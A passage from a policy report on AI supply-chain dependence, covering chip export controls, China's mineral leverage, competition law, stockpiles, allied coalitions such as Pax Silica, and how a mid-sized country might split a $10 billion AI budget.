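a year and pay for itself in under two months. At the Chinese price of $9 it would lose over $25 million a year. The refinery's costs are invented, but the two prices are so far apart that with realistic costs, too, a large profit would turn into a loss.

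Substitutes can help sooner. Repeated DUV exposures and slower memory have kept Huawei in business, though it produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Who would give way first?

Suppliers also have to fear retaliation. The United States needs Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory and the Netherlands' EUV machines, while those three need American technology. Japan sells machines and chemicals to all of them. China needs most of what these countries make, but it is also a customer they would struggle to replace. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) estimate that China accounts for between a third and a half of world chip demand, and report that it is probably still five to ten years from making its own EUV machines or chip design software. American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China (Ruberry, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance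 on China*, 2026). Even that small share matters, because a factory that lacks one essential chemical can't make chips.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip shocks. It based the estimate on input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A carmaker buys few chips itself, but its brakes and engine controls contain them, so a shortage reaches it through its suppliers. Epoch AI followed these purchases through both economies and modelled a crisis in Taiwan and a break in trade between China and the West. China's larger exposure probably reflects how much of the world's electronics it assembles.

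Estimates of the damage from a war over Taiwan, published by Insurance Journal (2026), point the same way but show a smaller difference.

| Economy | Fall in output in the first year of a Taiwan war |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

China's loss in this scenario is 1.7 times America's, perhaps because a war disrupts much more than chip supplies. South Korea and Japan, both American allies, would lose more than China, which gives them a strong reason to urge restraint.

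China would not necessarily give way first. A state can hold out for as long as it loses less than it would give up by yielding. If a shortage costs China 2.7 times as much each month as it costs the United States, the United States will outlast China only if China's stake in the dispute is less than 2.7 times America's. China's stake could easily be larger than that in a dispute over Taiwan, which Beijing regards as its own territory.

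The 2.7 figure also covers only chips, and China can retaliate by restricting other exports. Its rare-earth restrictions of 2025 won concessions from Washington, although China was the more exposed side in chips. The same year, it restricted exports of simple chips in a dispute with the Netherlands. The Dutch government had taken control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, on 30 September. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, and European carmakers warned that they would run out within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

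A threat can fail even when carrying it out would hurt both sides. Suppose that a cut-off would cost China 2.7 and the United States 1, and that the concession Washington wants would cost China 1. China does better to refuse if it puts the chance of a cut-off below

1 ÷ 2.7 = 37%.

If China guesses wrong, both countries lose. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) gives China some reason to guess low. It predicts that fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in influence among rival White House advisers will keep the United States from fully committing to either strict controls or freer trade. China might also refuse an acceptable demand because it expected more to follow.

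Carrying out a threat to cut off supply can also weaken that threat. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year of a complete break with China, leaving them less to spend on research. The table shows what the controls could gain in return, giving American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use in Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030.

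| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent American computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If China's production grows slowly regardless of US policy, strict controls more than triple the American lead. But if the controls make Chinese production grow quickly, as Nvidia has argued, strict controls don't increase the lead, which is five times under either policy.

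Smaller states may have more leverage than they realise. Liu and Turobov compared official AI strategies with countries' positions in the supply chain and found that some governments don't mention positions they hold. The strategies tend to cover language models and investment but leave out materials, packaging and networking equipment, which might be worth more in a negotiation.

### What competition law can stop

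An AI developer that paid all three HBM makers not to supply its rivals would risk prosecution in the United States, the European Union and South Korea. Competition authorities can void exclusive contracts, fine the companies and block mergers.

States are most effective when they act before the harm occurs. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, which licenses processor designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to hold those competitors back, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

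Cases about a company's conduct take much longer. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for giving computer makers rebates that shut out AMD, and the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of the fine in 2024. French officials searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 and two years later had announced no decision. Interim orders can be faster. In 2019, less than four months after opening a case against Broadcom, the Commission ordered it to stop enforcing exclusive terms for television and modem chips. If world computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer without new chips loses 26% of its share in four months. It could recover from that loss, but not from going without new chips throughout a fifteen-year case.

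Competition law also can't overrule an export control. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The US government later barred Nvidia from selling them its best chips. In September 2025 China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. It didn't say which ones, but Nvidia could hardly have met a duty to supply those chips without breaking US export rules.

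Some governments go further and require a monopolist to serve every buyer. In 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail, a power company that had refused to sell electricity to, or carry it for, towns that wanted to run their own systems. American courts have since become more reluctant to order companies to deal with rivals, partly because an owner who has to share a new plant has less reason to build it. A duty to serve suits electricity, where regulators already set prices and connection rules. It would do little for memory chips during a shortage, because someone would still have to ration them. If every buyer received 80% of its order, buyers would soon order more than they needed.

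Governments can also move domestic customers to the front of the queue, as the American Defense Production Act allows for scarce equipment such as transformers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such orders can easily go wrong and would rather see governments encourage more production. Each American customer given priority would also push foreign buyers further back.

### Stockpiles and second sources

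A government can build a stockpile without anyone's permission, and it works from the first day of a cut-off. Minerals suit this best. A normal year's yttrium oxide for Japan, about 980 tonnes, costs $9 million at the Chinese price. At the North American price it would cost

980,000 × $1,650 = $1.6 billion.

A two-year stockpile of minerals, bought in time, would have cost less than one modern fighter jet. Minerals also keep well, so the main risk is choosing the wrong ones.

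Chips are poorly suited to stockpiling because they become outdated while sitting unused. A state gets more from buying extra chips, using them every day, and dropping the least important work in a crisis. It makes sense to store the cheaper parts whose failure can stop a whole rack, such as pumps, power supplies and network cables.

Countries can share a reserve of an input that governments restrict for good reason, as they do with uranium through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, but the plants that make it can also make material for bombs, so the nuclear powers would like fewer countries to build them. In 2019 the agency opened a reserve of up to 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan, roughly enough for the first load of fuel for one large reactor. Donors, including the United States, the EU, the UAE and the investor Warren Buffett, gave $150 million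 for it. A country can buy from the reserve at market prices if an exceptional event has cut off its usual supply and it complies with the agency's inspections.

The reserve shows that suppliers can restrict an input and still promise it to others, if a neutral body holds the stock and the conditions are public. That promise is untested in a crisis, since no country bought from the reserve in its first six years. The reserve is also too small to supply more than one or two customers.

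For AI, countries could pool working machines. Suppose that six countries each run 50,000 H100-equivalents and promise a tenth to any member that loses its own supply. The other five would then provide

5 × 5,000 = 25,000,

enough to run open-weight models for 10 million regular users. The promise costs almost nothing until somebody needs it. It would fail if the same cut-off hit several members at once, or if Washington forbade them to serve the country it was punishing.

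A second source takes longer to set up than a stockpile but can last indefinitely. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, calls American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic but argues that diversified sourcing, mineral reserves, some new capacity and prequalified suppliers could greatly weaken China's leverage. A factory prequalifies a supplier by testing the supplier's material in advance, because a slight impurity can ruin wafers. The tests can take months, and a factory that starts them only after a cut-off spends those months short of material.

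Japan has been trying to secure a second source of rare earths for longer than any other country. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how China suspended rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 after a collision between ships near disputed islands. Japan then helped finance the Australian producer Lynas, and China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. But a second source protects a country only for the materials it produces. Lynas mostly produced the lighter rare earths, so Japan was still exposed when China restricted yttrium.

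Governments can deal with the risk of a price collapse by guaranteeing a minimum price. At $80 a kilogram, the invented refinery would earn $10 million a year and repay its cost in ten years. If the market price fell to $9, the government would have to pay

500,000 × ($80 − $9) = $35.5 million

a year. The US Defense Department gave the mining company MP Materials a similar guarantee in July 2025, at $110 a kilogram for ten years, for two rare earths used in magnets. Countries that buy the same material could share the bill. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that India, Japan and the United States lead on guaranteed purchases, while a country with few minerals of its own, such as South Korea, contributes finance and technology.

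### Are promises of access worth anything?

Negotiating a treaty costs less than building a refinery. Woodward and Rogoyski want states that depend on foreign AI to negotiate published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. They also want these states to use whatever else they supply as leverage. The exemptions for trusted partners in June 2026 suggest that Washington will negotiate such terms, though in that case it did so after the cut-off.

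World Trade Organization rules are slow and hard to enforce. The United States, the EU and Japan complained to the organisation about China's rare-earth quotas in March 2012. They won in August 2014, and China dropped the quotas the following January. The magnet industry could tolerate a wait of nearly three years, but it would ruin an AI developer. The losing government can now also stall a case by appealing, because the organisation's appeals body has no judges. Governments can also claim an exception for national security.

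Europe's experience with Galileo shows that allies may put little trust in an informal assurance. EU governments approved the satellite navigation system in 2002, even though GPS was free and Washington had stopped degrading its signal. Washington at first opposed Galileo, but in 2004 it signed an agreement to make the two systems work together. Galileo therefore improved Europe's bargaining position long before it offered its first services in December 2016. That delay was acceptable for satellite navigation, because a position fix accurate to a few metres was as useful in 2016 as in 2002. But an AI system that took fourteen years to reach a target set at the start would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

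Oil-producing countries had the opposite problem. They owned the resource, but foreign companies ran it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the sale of "sovereign" AI with the concessions that Western oil companies held in the Middle East. Under a concession, the company got exclusive rights to the oil and paid the government a royalty, which in Iran followed a mathematical formula. Governments and companies argued over the formula, which helped keep them from discussing who controlled production. Contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries formal ownership, but a government that couldn't examine how the company operated still had little more than "token authority".

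Iran had already learned this in 1951, when it nationalised its oil industry. The British company withdrew its engineers and organised a boycott, and exports almost stopped. Two years later Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister. Saudi Arabia moved more slowly, buying a quarter of Aramco, then an American company, in 1973 and the rest by 1980, while Saudi engineers and managers learned to run it. A state that wants to take over a foreign-run data centre would do better to copy Saudi Arabia and include training for local staff in the first contract.

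Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies bring the valuable part with them and can find land and electricity elsewhere. A country that hosts data centres therefore starts with less bargaining power than Saudi Arabia had.

Owning part of a foreign facility doesn't guarantee access to what it produces either. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion towards a French-led uranium enrichment plant in return for a right to a tenth of its output. The two governments fell out after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any uranium. A state that shares a training centre abroad should therefore keep a copy of each finished model at home.

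### Four ways of joining forces

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that no Western market is big enough to match China's combination of protected demand and vast production, so allies have to pool their demand. If they agreed to buy from suppliers outside China, those suppliers could afford to build bigger plants and charge lower prices. This is the best economic argument for a coalition, because a single country buys too little of some inputs, such as refined minerals, to support a factory.

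Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose network of democracies led by the United States. Members would speed up approval of each other's investments, pool capital and get preferential access to American chips. They think the United States needs partners because its grid and local opposition limit how much it can build, while the partners have electricity, money and sites.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and describes a joint project between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies to train frontier models together. The project would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, where partners are placed in three tiers by how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and how soon. A junior partner also risks expulsion. Turkey helped pay for the F-35 and made parts for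 it, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system.

Belfield thinks the allies have some leverage over the terms. If Washington left them out, they could build their own project with Dutch machines, East Asian chips, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. He accepts that this is a poor second choice, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so Washington could probably obstruct the project through its export rules.

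Pax Silica is the one scheme that governments have started. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel joined the United States in signing its declaration in December 2025, and Qatar, the UAE and India signed within about two months. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, took part in the launch but didn't sign. The declaration mentions cooperation on minerals, chips, energy and AI but creates no binding duty to supply. Washington has said it will set up an investment consortium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find few signs of what other tools it will use.

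Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy does not require a bloc. A state protects itself by combining several cheaper measures: negotiated access, its own computers for running models, stored copies of open-weight models, regional pooling, trained people and sound basic cybersecurity.

| Scheme | Members | What members get | What happens if a member breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute coalition (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | The United States and other democracies | Faster approvals, shared investment, preferential chip exports | It could lose its preferences; no formal structure |
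| Allied project (Belfield) | The United States, democratic allies and companies | Jointly trained frontier models, by tier | It could lose access to chips and models |
| Pax Silica | The United States and its signatories | Cooperation on supply chains, possible investment | Nothing specified |
| Layered strategy (Woodward and Rogoyski) | Any state, alone or in a regional group | A working fallback and better terms of access | Depends on each contract or treaty |

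None of these would have prevented the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, and only the layered strategy would reliably have left a state with AI it could still use the next day.

### A cartel, or too many frontier developers?

A coalition that controls every step in making chips could do to outsiders what its members fear China will do to them. Belfield also proposes an agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without certified rules for frontier AI couldn't import the best chips. Countries that had no part in writing the rules might reasonably call this a cartel. On Cournot's arithmetic, suppliers of different inputs would charge less if they cooperated, so outsiders have more reason to fear exclusion than high prices.

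Supporters can reply that the conditions would be public and any country could meet them. That is a good answer only if an independent body, not Washington, judges compliance. On the model of the uranium reserve, every country that accepts inspections could also be guaranteed enough computing power for its hospitals, schools and offices, whether or not it joins the coalition. Excluded countries would then have less reason to build a rival supply chain or buy smuggled chips.

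The other objection is that helping more states reach the frontier makes AI more dangerous. Suppose that each frontier developer has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident each year. With one developer the annual risk is 2%, and with five it is

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%.

Having more developers also creates more places to steal a model from, and perhaps more pressure to skip tests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that a clear lead for democracies would reduce that pressure. Their argument is a better case for a few strong developers among allies than for one in every country.

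A joint project answers the objection more directly, because it replaces several developers with one. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and the low feasibility ranking may outweigh the rest. He also describes chips that would begin a training run only after every partner had approved it cryptographically. Each partner could then veto the others' training runs, so a project designed for safety could bring back the dependence its members joined to escape.

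The safety objection applies much less to capacity for running models, because a state that runs an existing open-weight model adds no new frontier system. The state must still control what its AI agents can access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the safeguards on open-weight models can be trained out, and they want limited permissions, divided networks and monitoring to become a core part of national cybersecurity.

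### How to divide 10 billion dollars

The example country with 10 million regular AI users has $10 billion to spend over five years, or 0.4% of its output a year. Woodward and Rogoyski's basic measures are cheap. They estimate that domestic machines for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, an adapted national model under $10 million, and testing and training tens of millions a year. The rest of the budget can extend the service to the whole public and pay for some protection against worse events.

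| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| 50,000 H100-equivalents for running models, at three sites, bought in two rounds | 2.5 |
| Electricity, generators, fuel, spare parts and upkeep | 0.5 |
| About 400 engineers and testers | 0.3 |
| A third of a joint training programme | 3.0 |
| Closed frontier models from two suppliers, for the hardest work | 1.5 |
| Mineral stocks, prequalified suppliers and price guarantees | 0.3 |
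| Local-language data, tests and adapted models | 0.2 |
| Basic cybersecurity for hospitals, utilities and ministries | 0.7 |
| Reserve for delays and price rises | 1.0 |

The country needs only 25,000 H100-equivalents to serve its users today. The other half allows for growth and replaces a store of spare chips. If a tenth of the chips fail each year and no new ones arrive, the number falls to 25,000 after

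ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 = 6.6 years.

Demand will probably grow in the meantime, so the government would have to start rationing earlier. Buying in two rounds spreads the risk that a new export rule or a better chip appears just after the government has spent the money.

The closed models should come from suppliers in different countries, as Woodward and Rogoyski advise, with a stored open-weight model as the fallback. Storing the weights matters because American officials have considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, so downloads could end as suddenly as a subscription. The engineers need to regularly practise switching to the fallback, and they need enough machines in one place to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, twice the earlier minimum of 32.

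| Cut-off | What the country would lose | How long it could manage |
|---|---|---|
| One closed foreign model | Its best tool for some difficult work | Indefinitely, using the other supplier and its own machines |
| All closed foreign models | The best models for everyone | Indefinitely, with weaker models |
| American chips, parts and updates | A tenth of its chips each year, and 60% of its share of world computing in the first | Several years for everyday services, about a year for frontier ambitions |
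| New open-weight models | Free improvements | A year or two, then it would need the joint programme |
| Chinese minerals | Production at any local factories that use them | About two years, if it had stored the right ones |
| The national grid | All but the most important services | Days, or longer with fuel deliveries |

The country would be worst off if several of these happened together. A war that closed shipping lanes and damaged the grid could leave it with machines and models it could not run. The generators and fuel therefore deserve priority over more chips, although they cost much less.

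The $3 billion for joint training is the hardest item to defend. Three similar countries would have $9 billion between them. Installing 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $5 billion, the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's range of $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips, leaving $4 billion for researchers, power and some newer chips. That is enough to start following the frontier, but with a constant budget the programme would fall another three to five months behind each year. The countries would also have to agree on a single site, which two of them would not host.

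A government could reasonably leave this item out and spend $7 billion if it expects Chinese and American companies to keep publishing open-weight models. If it expects them to stop, it would need to commit the money now, because the programme would take years to assemble. Spending the whole $10 billion on a national training programme would give the government full control over the models but leave little for the machines, electricity and staff that keep public services running when a foreign supplier stops.
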